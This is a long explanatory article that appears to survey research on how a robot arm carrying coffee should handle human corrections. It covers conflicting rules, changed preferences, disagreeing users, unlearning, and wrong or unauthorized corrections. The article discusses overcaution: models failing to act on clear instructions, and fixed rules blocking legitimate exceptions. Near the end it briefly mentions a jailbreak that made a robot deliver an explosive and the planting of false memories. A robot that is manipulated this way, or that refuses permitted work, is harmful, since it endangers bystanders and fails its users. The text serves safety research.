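Success can mean finishing the task or following the person's requirement. Chen and colleagues' pasta-box test measured task completion, with a gain of four successes in six. To test whether the coffee arm follows a requirement, someone would say "not over the laptop" once, and researchers would later count how often the cup passed over a laptop with and without the saved correction. The laptop would have to be on the shortest route, and nobody could step in during the delivery. In some trials the arm should carry a dry sponge, to show whether it also applies the rule where it isn't needed.

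## What happens when corrections contradict each other or people change their minds?

A robot that keeps every correction will eventually have some that conflict. For example, someone might say "not over the laptop" on Monday and "just go over it" on Friday, when the laptop is shut. These conflicts come in four kinds, and a remedy for one kind can do harm when applied to another.

| Kind of conflict | Example |
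|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | "Always pass to the left of the laptop" and "always pass to the right of it" |
| Jointly impossible rules | "Stay away from the laptop" and "stay away from the phone," when there isn't room to do both |
| Changed preference | The owner bought a waterproof keyboard and no longer minds |
| Disagreement between people | A guest wants the coffee quickly, and the laptop's owner wants a detour |

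Someone who tells a robot "left" one day and "right" the next may have changed their mind, or both corrections may still hold under conditions nobody mentioned, such as where the power cord was. A conflict is harder to notice when two rules can't both be followed but neither contradicts the other as worded.

### Rules that work only separately

Suppose stacks of boxes leave the coffee arm a single passage, 100 centimeters wide. A laptop is centered 25 centimeters from the left side, and a phone is centered 75 centimeters from it. The robot has learned to keep every part of the cup at least 20 centimeters from the center of each device. That rules out the space from 5 to 45 centimeters around the laptop and from 55 to 95 centimeters around the phone. The cup is 8 centimeters wide, so it fits through the 10-centimeter gap between them.

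The person watches the cup go through and says, "Further away." The robot raises both distances to 25 centimeters. The laptop now blocks everything from 0 to 50 and the phone everything from 50 to 100, so no gap remains. If either device were absent, the cup would have half the passage to itself. With both present,

gap = 50 − distance from laptop − distance from phone

The cup fits only if the two distances add up to 42 centimeters or less. Raising just one of them to 25 centimeters would have left a 5-centimeter gap, which is too narrow.

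The robot has to test its rules together in each new layout, because it could not have found this problem by comparing the two rules when it stored them. In a passage 116 centimeters wide, with each device in the middle of its half, the same rules would leave a gap of 8 centimeters. Conflicts also become more likely as rules accumulate, especially in a system like that of Santos and colleagues, where the failure set can only grow.

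### What the planner does when no path is allowed

A cost-based planner still delivers the coffee. Any path between the two devices must come too close to them by a total of 8 centimeters, and the form of the penalty determines how the planner divides that total. If the penalty grows with the square of the intrusion and both rules have the same weight, the cup goes down the middle, 4 centimeters too close to each device. If the penalty is proportional to the intrusion and the laptop has a slightly larger weight, the cup keeps its required distance from the laptop and passes 8 centimeters too close to the phone. In both cases, the planner returns a path without warning anyone that it breaks a rule.

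If conflicting corrections leave no allowed path, a planner that treats them as hard limits stops the arm. This is safer, but the person sees only a robot that has stopped working after a reasonable request.

The situation is worse if the person says "further away" while the cup is already in the passage. Suppose the cup is exactly in the middle, 4 centimeters inside each forbidden area, and a barrier-function filter is running with α set to 1 per second. The laptop rule requires the cup to move right at 4 centimeters per second or more, and the phone rule requires it to move left at least as fast, so no movement satisfies both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies cases where several safety rules put conflicting bounds on movement in one direction. For linear systems, it identifies conditions under which the filter will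 always have a permitted action. But tuning the filter cannot make room for the cup between two forbidden areas that touch.

When no action is permitted, a filter of this kind returns none. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the usual remedy is to let the filter violate the safety condition at a penalty while keeping the motor limits fixed. A larger penalty weight makes the violation smaller, but some generally remains at any finite weight. In the passage, a filter softened this way with equal weights would let the cup continue down the middle, just like the cost-based planner. A constraint that the robot stored as a hard limit would then have become a cost, even though no one decided to change it.

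### Finding the rules that conflict

A more useful robot would report which rules are in conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two definitions for this in a planning assistant that isn't a robot. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, with none removed unnecessarily. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so those two form the unsolvable subset, and shopping isn't part of it. Dropping either dinner or the match solves the problem, so each is a minimal correction set by itself.

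In the passage between the laptop and the phone, the robot might have a dozen rules, including ones about tilt and speed, but only the two distance rules conflict. If it identifies those two, it could tell the person, "I can't stay 25 centimeters from both the laptop and the phone," which is more helpful than "no path found." But the number of sets of conflicting rules can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so finding all of them may take too long.

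*Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) looks for a minimal set of a robot's requirements that it cannot guarantee together, assuming the user has described the robot's surroundings correctly. In *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning*, Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2026) look for the smallest number of obstacles whose removal would open a path. An obstacle counts only once, however often the path crosses it, so the best route to a halfway point may not be part of the best complete route. A planner therefore can't rely on building its answer from the best partial routes. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

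The faster method found the minimum number of obstacles to remove in three of six test problems and removed at most 31.25% more than necessary in the others. It was 3.4 to 33.7 times as fast as exact search. In one test, a robot arm had to reach an object behind clutter. A simple greedy search chose seven objects to remove and the new method chose two, which cut the total planning time from about 85 seconds to 31.

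The method's obstacles are physical objects, but it could treat the forbidden areas around the laptop and phone as obstacles too. However, it counts every removal equally, so it could drop either the laptop rule or the phone rule. The robot also doesn't need to drop a whole rule to get through. It could suggest a distance of 21 centimeters from each device, or ask someone to move the phone 8 centimeters to the right so that it can follow both rules in full.

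### Deciding which rule gives way

If nobody is available to choose, the robot needs an order of priority. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for cars that prefers the path that breaks the most important rule least, and considers the next rule only if two paths are equal on the first. In one example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the best path leaves the lane, passes the vehicle without a collision and then returns.

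Their planner still ends up with a single number for each path, but it avoids the trade-offs of ordinary weights by sorting violations into a limited number of levels. Suppose each rule has four levels, from 0 for no violation to 3 for the worst:

score = 4 × laptop level + phone level

A path that is perfect for the laptop and as bad as possible for the phone scores 3. A path with even the mildest laptop violation scores at least 4, so the laptop always takes precedence. But the planner can't distinguish violations within the same level. In the passage, this order would put all 8 centimeters of intrusion on the phone's side.

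Planners that break rules as little as possible go back at least to 2013. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) finds a path that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no path can satisfy all of it. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) requires the robot to reach its goal, then minimizes violations of its safety rules by priority, and finally minimizes travel time. Because the goal comes first, this planner would take the coffee through the passage however close it came to the laptop. That may be right for a car that must not stay stuck in traffic, but an arm carrying coffee can usually wait.

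The robot also needs a source for the priority order, because a correction like "not over the laptop" doesn't establish whether protecting the laptop matters more than protecting the phone. Some systems allow a partial order that leaves certain rules unranked. Halder and colleagues note that the planner may then find several solutions with no way to choose between them.

### Asking which rule to relax

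People often accept exceptions to their own rules once they see the alternative. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), users drew traffic rules for a robot on a map. The robot then showed them its current path for a task beside an alternative that could break some of the rules, and learned from their choices how much weight to give each rule. After up to 20 questions, all but one user had accepted an alternative path, and the robot's performance on its tasks had improved by 14% on average. The method in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) avoids pointless questions by grouping weights that the user could not tell apart.

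This is good evidence that people can state a rule more strictly at first than they need to. But those rules were about where a robot may drive and how long its trips take, so people may be less flexible about coffee and laptops.

The penalties that Derner assigned to a robot's mistakes suggest when it should ask. If an instruction is impossible, the penalty is 1 for asking and 0 for refusing. If it is ambiguous, the penalty is 0 for asking and 3 for refusing. Going ahead carries a penalty of 3 or 5, so it is never the best choice here. In the passage, the request is impossible if the person will accept no smaller distance. Otherwise it is ambiguous, and the robot only needs to know which distance to reduce. If q is the probability that the request is impossible, the expected penalty is q for asking and 3 × (1 − q) for refusing, so the robot should ask unless q is above 75%.

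Robots' planning models don't reliably hold back when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some were contradictory, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it." The best model withheld action or asked for clarification on 39.0% of the instructions, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so on 16.5%. Better prompting raised Gemini's figure to 93.6%, but the benchmark included no ordinary requests, so it can't show whether the prompted model would hold back on those too. The models also received each instruction without any history, so the test doesn't cover requests that conflict with an earlier correction.

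### When the person changes their mind

The simplest way to handle a changed preference is to replace the old statement with the newest one. *CarryOn* stores each preference in the user's profile under a key, such as "diet," and a new value for the key replaces the old one. If the user withdraws a preference, the system deletes the entry. It also tries to keep temporary wishes out of the profile, so "I don't want meat today" affects only the current task, whereas "from now on" signals a lasting change.

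The researchers tested this on a real robot that made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. A user stated a dietary preference, the researchers restarted the program, and the user then asked only for a sandwich. The robot's planner chose the right step in 24 of 24 subtasks. After the user revised the preference in another conversation, it chose correctly in 20 of 24. The researchers counted correct steps, not finished sandwiches, and a single wrong step, such as adding ham for a vegetarian, can violate the preference. With so few subtasks, the difference could also be due to chance.

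Replacement works only if the new statement has the same key as the old one. If the robot filed "not over the laptop" under "laptop" and later files "don't worry about the electronics" under "electronics," it has two entries that disagree. *CarryOn* instructs its language model to delete outdated entries when it adds a new one, so the result depends on whether the model identifies the old entry as outdated. Replacement doesn't help with the passage, because the laptop rule and the phone rule have separate keys and both are current. If the newest rule canceled any earlier rule that conflicted with it, a remark about the phone would remove the laptop's protection.

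A stricter policy is to remove a rule only when the user explicitly takes it back. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software. No robot is involved, but the problem is similar. A user might say, "In this project, do not add new dependencies," and expect the agent to remember. TellOnce stores the rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions. Later remarks can revise or replace it, but every change must be based on the user's own words. For example, a stored preference for short answers changes if the user says "from now on, be more detailed," but not if they say "be detailed this time."

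In a test with 192 instructions, the system stored none of the 48 that applied only to the current task and 113 of the 120 that should last. A smaller test used 16 real corrections that affected existing rules. The system chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, but it also identified the right rule to update in only 13. Most errors occurred when several stored rules had similar meanings. A robot with separate rules for the laptop, the phone and "electronics" would have the same difficulty.

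Zhou and colleagues also measured how often agents broke users' preferences in later tasks without further correction. On one benchmark, TellOnce agents did so in 34.7% to 68.8% of cases, depending on the language model, compared with 73.6% to 88.1% for the best alternative and nearly 100% for agents without memory. On a travel-planning benchmark, the rate was 12.6% to 14.5% for TellOnce agents and 15.6% to 36.5% for the same alternative. Much of the gain on the first benchmark came from checking the agent's work against the rules, since agents that were only shown the relevant rules as text broke them more often. The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test long interactions in which preferences change repeatedly.

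Requiring a retraction protects rules from accidental deletion, but it also keeps rules that people have stopped caring about. Someone who has put the laptop away may ask, "Why are you going the long way around?" The question doesn't retract the rule, but it should make the robot less sure that the rule still applies. Old rules also make relevant ones harder to select. TellOnce selected 93.3% of the rules relevant to a task when its library held 47 rules, but 80.0% when it held 497.

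Disuse is a poor sign that a rule is obsolete, since nobody needs to mention the laptop while the arm avoids it. Letting unused rules expire would keep the library small but risk deleting rules people still want. CRAFT's results after unannounced rule changes showed that waiting for people to object doesn't work well either. FLEX can drop a feature, but only if someone says to ignore it.

### When two people disagree

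If a guest says "go over it" after the owner has said "not over the laptop," the robot shouldn't automatically follow the newest statement, because the owner hasn't changed their mind. *CarryOn* keeps a separate profile for each user. Its planner can see every profile but is instructed to use only facts about the person making the request. In a test with two users who had different homes and habits, the planner chose correctly in 16 of 18 subtasks for one of them.

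Storing corrections in each person's profile makes sense for sandwich preferences, but a rule that protects someone's property, such as a laptop, should apply whoever is giving the orders. If the rule is stored in the owner's profile, it no longer applies when a guest orders coffee. The robot also treats whoever last gave their name as the current speaker, so it could file a bystander's objection under the wrong person.

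*COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that handles several kinds of interruption, including a command from a second person during a task. A language model receives five examples of how the original user resolved earlier conflicts, each with a picture and a level of urgency. It predicts what that user would want now and does not use the second person's preferences.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, weigh both people's reasons. Each option and each reason starts with a base score from 0 to 1. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the reasons for it and subtracts those of the reasons against it. If the result, E, is positive, the option's strength is

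base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²)

and if E is negative, it is

base − base × E² / (1 + E²)

Suppose the robot can go over the laptop or wait, and both options start with a strength of 0.5. The guest's reason for going over it, that the coffee is getting cold, has a score of 0.5. The owner's reason for waiting, that an open laptop is easy to damage, has a score of 0.8. For going over the laptop, E is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which lowers the strength to 0.46. For waiting, E is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which raises the strength to 0.54, so the robot waits. Then the robot sees that the laptop is shut. This counts against the owner's reason with a strength of 1 and lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.4. Going over the laptop now has a strength of 0.505 and waiting has 0.495, so the robot goes over the laptop. If the two were tied, the robot could ask for more information.

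This method lets people see which reasons decided the matter, and the decision can change as soon as the situation does. But someone has to choose the scores, and small differences between them can reverse the result. The method also has no built-in way to account for ownership, so a few good reasons for fast coffee could outweigh a laptop owner's objection to putting the laptop at risk. Civit and colleagues illustrated the method with a caregiver and an older adult who disagree during a health assessment, but did not test it on a robot with real users.

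### Removing one person's corrections

Sometimes a robot should forget everything a particular person taught it, because they moved out or their corrections were wrong. If the corrections are stored as written rules, the operator can delete the ones under that person's name. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) shows that removing one person's influence is much harder when corrections have changed a neural network. The users in the study were scripted programs that corrected simulated robots physically, not in words. Because everything was simulated, the researchers could rerun the whole history without one user and compare the result with what each method of forgetting produced.

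Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest produced the wrong result, mainly because it lost the order in which the robot had learned. When users had corrected the robot by taking over its controls, repeating the other users' training sessions in their original order worked as well as possible given the random variation in training.

No method fully removed a person's influence when users had only nudged the robot. A nudge that moves the robot 30% of the way toward what the user wants leaves 70% of the robot's own action in the recording, and earlier users had shaped that action. The removed person had also changed which situations the other users saw and corrected.

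The robot also remained partly influenced by one person's corrections after that person stopped giving them and everyone else continued. One simulated user had taught the robot to prefer a certain gap in a wall, while all the remaining users preferred the other gap. At first, the robot used the unwanted gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot this user had never corrected. After eight more rounds of training, the difference was still 10 points because the old corrections remained in the training data. Deleting them reduced the difference to 1 point.

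Written rules can have a similar problem. Suppose the laptop's owner says "not over the laptop," so the arm starts to pass over a pile of papers instead, and a housemate says "not over the papers." If the owner moves out and the robot deletes only the owner's rule, it will keep avoiding the papers, although the housemate might never have mentioned them if the arm had kept to its original route. If the robot had recorded what it was doing at each correction and which rules were in force, it could at least ask the housemate whether the second rule still matters.

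## Can a correction make the robot less safe?

A correction can add a restriction, such as "not over the laptop", or lift one, such as "it's fine, go over it". If the robot wrongly accepts a restriction, it has fewer routes to choose from and usually takes a longer one. If it wrongly accepts a permission, it may spill coffee on the keyboard, and saving that permission carries the same risk into every later delivery. The software agents tested by Liang and colleagues made this mistake when they turned permission to skip one check into a standing rule.

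Accepting every restriction and questioning every permission is a reasonable starting point for a robot, but a restriction can hurt someone too.

### How an added restriction can cause harm

Suppose the arm has two open routes, one over the laptop and one 10 centimeters from the hand of someone sitting beside it. "Not over the laptop" rules out the first route, so the arm carries hot coffee past the hand. The danger is greater if the robot stores the correction as a hard limit but treats distance from people as a preference it can trade against other goals. The planner may then move the coffee closer to the hand to keep its full distance from the laptop, which gives the laptop more protection than the person.

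A safety filter can create the same problem more suddenly. Santos and colleagues' filter avoids only what is in its failure set, so if the person isn't in it, the filter may move the cup toward them while steering away from the laptop.

Stopping isn't always safe either. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that abrupt braking can spill a hot drink. It cites an experiment in which a robot arm was carrying water. With a controller that ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With a controller that allowed for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. If someone says "not over the laptop" late, the robot may not have time for the slower stop.

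A restriction can also rule out the place where the robot would have stopped. Suppose the only clear space on the table is next to the laptop, and the robot broadens the correction to "keep drinks away from the laptop." It then has to hold hot coffee in the air until somebody makes room. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should always keep at least one safe way to stop or recover. The robot could check for this before adopting a correction and tell the person if the new rule leaves nowhere to put the cup.

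Another useful check is to try a new rule on past tasks. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that learn from their own failures in text-based simulations, without human corrections. A language model writes each rule by filling in one of six fixed patterns, and a separate program blocks any action that breaks it. In an early test on a simulated shopping website, the model wrote a rule from failed attempts alone, and the rule wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful attempts.

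The researchers therefore showed the model successes as well as failures, and tested each proposed rule on recorded attempts before using it. To pass, a rule had to catch at least 30% of the failed attempts without blocking too many useful actions. On separate test recordings, the rate of harmful blocking was 6.5% for rules that passed and 23.1% for rules that didn't.

A coffee arm could replay last week's deliveries in the same way. But a replay shows only which movements the rule would have blocked, not where the arm would have gone instead, so it could fail to reveal the danger to the hand beside the laptop. Like MEMO, the arm might also reject a valid correction just because it changes a route that has always worked.

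### When the speaker is wrong about the scene

Someone may say "go over it, the laptop's shut" when it is open. The system that Cheng and colleagues built for mistaken corrections, called GAVA, treats such a statement as a hypothesis until the robot observes something that supports or contradicts it. Until then, the claim is unknown, and the robot chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. If π is the probability that the claim is true, the costs of the two simplest responses are:

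- accept: (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim
- reject: π × cost of rejecting a true claim

The robot compares these with the costs of asking the speaker and of going to look. In the saltshaker example, π was 0.5 and either mistake cost 1, so accepting and rejecting each had an expected cost of 0.5. Asking cost 0.25 and looking cost 0.10, so the robot went to look. It found the cabinet closed and learned nothing about the saltshaker, so the claim stayed unknown until the robot had opened the door and seen everything inside.

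The same formulas show why permissions need stronger evidence than restrictions. Suppose the penalty is 20 for carrying coffee over an open laptop and 1 for a needless detour. If the robot can't look or ask, it should accept "the laptop's shut, go over it" only if the claim is more than 95% likely to be true, but it should accept "the laptop's open, go around" if that claim is more than about 5% likely. If glancing at the laptop has a penalty of 0.1, the robot should look before acting on the permission unless it is more than 99.5% sure the laptop is shut. These figures assume that the detour is harmless, and they would change if it took the coffee past someone's hand.

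Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA at 162 points in simulated household tasks. At each point, a simulated user made a true claim and a false one about where an object was, each worded three ways, for 972 corrections in all. GAVA judged every one correctly, and so did a robot that always went to look. A robot that accepted every correction was right half the time. GAVA's perfect score is largely due to the simulation, where looking in a cabinet returns a complete and accurate list of its contents. A camera in a real kitchen may miss an object or mistake a folder for a laptop.

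The researchers then tried to reduce checking by using data on where objects usually are. This lowered the average effort spent on actions and questions by about half a step per scenario, compared with initially giving every claim a 50% chance of being true. The robot made four wrong judgments in 340 scenarios and four in another 308. In the second set, a robot that used the same data but never looked or asked made 32 wrong judgments. The comparison with a robot that could ask but not look was inconclusive, so it is unclear how much looking helps a robot that can already ask.

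Asking helps only if the second answer is more reliable than the first. When the simulated speaker was unreliable, a version of GAVA that assumed perfect answers made the wrong decision 7.6% of the time. A version that allowed for unreliable answers made no wrong decisions, although its lower overall cost could have been due to chance.

This kind of check can also catch some speech errors, because it tests the claim the robot received, regardless of where the mistake came from. But it can't catch a true claim that the robot applies too broadly, such as when it saves "the laptop's shut" as a lasting permission.

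Tsai and colleagues propose storing each safety rule with the object it concerns and the evidence needed to lift it. In their example, a robot wipes up paint with a cloth, and another task interrupts it while rinsing the cloth. A record marked "cleaned" isn't enough to let the robot use the cloth on a light-colored chair. The restriction ends when the robot verifies that this cloth is clean or an authorized person changes the rule. For the coffee arm, the restriction could lapse while the camera shows a closed lid and return when the lid opens. Tsai and colleagues have not built or tested such a system.

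### Who may change a rule

A speaker can describe the scene correctly without having the authority to change a rule. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who bars a robot from one room but lets a guest send it to fetch things. If the guest asks it to enter that room, the robot should treat this as a request, not as a change to the rule. The robot can learn about a hazard from a warning label, but it shouldn't treat the label as authority to change the rules either. When the homeowner allows an exception for one room, the restrictions on other rooms should stay in place.

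Most VLAs have no built-in way to make these distinctions, because they receive the task and any safety rule as one piece of text. Tsai and colleagues suggest giving the network separate inputs for the two and adding a check outside the network on who may change the rule. They leave open whether the network would still treat the two inputs differently after further training.

Robots have been able to follow simple rules about authority for years. In a demonstration described in *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019), someone tells a small robot to refuse commands from a man named Rick and complain instead. When the robot knows that Rick is speaking, it answers, "I don't take orders from you." But it obeys anyone it doesn't recognize, so Rick could get around the rule if the robot failed to recognize him. When someone asks a robot to lift a restriction, it is safer for the robot to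 refuse unless it recognizes the speaker as someone with the right to lift it.

A guest who sees coffee about to spill should be able to stop the arm, so the owner shouldn't be the only person who can add restrictions. One workable arrangement would let anyone add a temporary restriction but let only the owner make it permanent or lift it. The robot would still have to check that obeying a guest's restriction wouldn't make it move the cup toward someone.

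Even an authorized person can't reasonably accept every risk. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a person should be able to override a robot's refusal. The examples in the last column apply its categories to the coffee arm.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | A box blocks every route |
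| It endangers the user | Yes | The user wants a very hot cup handed to them |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No | The cup would pass over someone else's hand |
| It endangers the robot | In an emergency | Coffee could drip into a joint |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | The user wants a cup that belongs to somebody else |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency | The arm is busy with another delivery |

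The second and third rows differ mainly because users can consent to a risk to themselves, but not on behalf of a person sitting nearby. To override a refusal, the user must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the objection is legal or ethical, Slavkovik and colleagues also want a dialogue in which the user responds to the robot's reasons.

The table alone doesn't determine what the robot should do about a laptop, because that also depends on who owns it. Speakers can accept a risk to their own laptop, but if it belongs to someone else, the owner hasn't consented. Slavkovik and colleagues raise ownership only for damage to the robot itself, but it matters just as much for other people's property. They also cite Briggs and Scheutz, whose tests for a command include whether the robot's social role obliges it to obey the speaker. Under that test, a robot could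 refuse a guest's "go over it" even when the same words from the owner would be enough.

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already requires makers of mobile machines to prevent unauthorized use of the controls where necessary. This requirement is harder to apply to speech, because anyone in the room can talk to the robot, and the robot has to identify the speaker.

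Some speakers will also try to cause harm. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes how researchers persuaded a chatbot to deliver an explosive device despite its maker's safeguards. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that planting false memories in a robot can make it repeat unsafe behavior. An ordinary request made without bad intent can also be dangerous. The Penn researchers note that pouring hot water is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

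### Choosing whether to execute, ask or refuse

A robot will often be unsure whether a request is mistaken, unauthorized or fine. Derner's system, CATWAY, applies here too, because its "unsafe" category includes requests from people who aren't entitled to make them. Its full table of costs is:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
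| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone says "it's fine, go over it," and the robot estimates that the request is 85% likely to be clear, 5% likely to be ambiguous and 10% likely to be unsafe. The expected costs are:

- execute: 0.05 × 5 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.25
- ask: 0.85 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.05
- refuse: 0.85 × 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.55

The robot should therefore ask, even though the request is probably safe. Executing it would be the best choice only if the penalty for an unsafe action were below 8.

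CATWAY gets the probabilities from a language model. It prompts the model ten times to classify the request, and also has it score how ambiguous, impossible and risky the request is. A statistical formula combines the results. The model often gives the same classification all ten times, so the scores are needed to tell a fairly safe request from a very safe one. In two of the six model setups that Derner tested, a version that used only the classifications never carried out a clear instruction.

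On household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two kinds of prompt and an agent with no such check. In two new settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot, CATWAY was tested without further adjustment. Its cost was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. In all these tests, the models only made decisions about written text.

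Derner built CATWAY for instructions, which do damage only once if they are wrong. A wrong correction can do damage on every delivery until somebody notices. Asking is no more trouble for a correction than for an instruction, so a robot has more reason to ask when the correction is a lasting one.

The second difference is that people often repeat a correction when the robot questions it. After the person replies, CATWAY makes a new estimate and then chooses only between executing and refusing. If the person just says "yes, go over it" and the probabilities stay the same, executing has a cost of 2.25 and refusing has a cost of 3.55, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop despite the remaining 10% chance that this is unsafe. Derner assigns a cost of 2 to asking about an unsafe instruction because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. A robot that asks about a permission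 should therefore ask about something it can check, such as whether the lid is shut, rather than just ask for a second yes.

### Rules that no correction can loosen

Some rules are too important to depend on an estimate that a speaker can influence, so the operator or maker sets them as declared rules, which learned constraints can't loosen. In CRAFT, the learning program can only propose actions, and a separate supervisor decides which ones reach the robot. According to Zhang and colleagues, no learned proposal can relax a declared rule, and a successful action can't cancel a prohibition. For example, if a rule forbids carrying coffee over a laptop, it still applies after the arm has done so ten times without a spill.

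The effect is that an action has to pass both sets of rules:

allowed actions = allowed by the declared rules ∩ allowed by the learned constraints

Because the result is an intersection, a correction can remove actions from the set the operator approved but never add any. "It's fine, go over it" can cancel an earlier spoken correction, "not over the laptop," but not a declared rule against carrying liquids over electronics.

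A program outside the language model has to enforce such rules. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of MetaAct, agents broke certain rules in 70% of attempts at simulated science tasks, whether or not the prompt stated the rules. When a separate program blocked the forbidden actions, the rate fell to 0%. On the shopping website, stating the rules only lowered the rate from 40% to 39%, while blocking lowered it to 1%. The researchers at Penn also recommend combining written rules for the model with safety checks at several stages, so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. The EU regulation similarly requires the control systems of autonomous mobile machines to carry out their safety functions even when someone is giving orders remotely.

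A declared rule also makes the robot refuse legitimate exceptions. If the laptop's owner has bought a waterproof keyboard and says "go over it," the arm will still take the detour. If the rule itself is wrong, the operator has to change it, because nobody can fix it by talking to the robot. Until then, people may work around the robot, such as by carrying the coffee themselves.

Declared rules also don't solve the problem of harmful restrictions. In the example with two routes, the declared rules might allow both, and the correction "not over the laptop" would leave only the route past the person's hand. A declared rule to keep hot drinks 30 centimeters from people's hands would block that route too. The arm would then have to stop, which is safe only if it still has somewhere to put the cup. The operator therefore needs to declare rules that protect people and a safe way to stop, so that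 a correction about property can't override either.

Slavkovik and colleagues' distinction suggests also declaring rules that protect other people, since the speaker can't accept a risk on their behalf. A rule that protects only the speaker's own laptop can stay among the learned constraints, where the speaker can lift it.

### How robots respond to wrong corrections

Few tests have deliberately given robots bad corrections. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did so with five VLAs in simulation. A vision-language model watched each failed attempt and wrote a correction. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. The model also wrote a reversed version of each correction, which might give the opposite direction or name the wrong part of the object to grasp. Each VLA then tried again from the same starting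 position with the original correction, the reversed one, or no correction but a new random seed.

| VLAs | Failed attempts | Succeeded with no correction | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general ones | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

No model showed a statistically clear difference between the correct and reversed versions of a correction. Both did worse than retrying without a correction, although that comparison is less even because the corrected attempts reused the random seed that had already failed. The robots seem fairly resistant to bad advice only because they made so little use of any advice, and they would be just as likely to ignore a useful correction such as "not over the laptop."

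Training can make robots more responsive to corrections. After Park and colleagues trained VLAs on descriptions of each part of a movement, the robot moved in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of attempts, up from about 53%, which is close to chance. Task success did not consistently improve. *RoboThink* reports a similar difference between two policies given feedback about the robot drifting off course. One shifted its movement in the same direction whether it received the feedback or its opposite. The other, trained with the paper's own method, followed the feedback closely and moved the other way when the feedback was reversed.

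A robot that follows good corrections more faithfully will therefore tend to follow bad ones more faithfully too. Better training makes it more important to check corrections before they reach the policy, as GAVA does with facts and CATWAY with instructions. Nobody has yet combined such a check with a more responsive policy and tested the combination on a real robot.

None of these tests measured physical harm. Park and colleagues counted completed tasks, Derner scored written decisions, and Cheng and colleagues assigned a fixed penalty to each mistake. In GAVA's simulation, every method finished every task, even the one that accepted all the false claims, because a robot that looked in the wrong cabinet could try the next one. A robot that acts on a false claim that "the laptop's shut" may not be able to try again.
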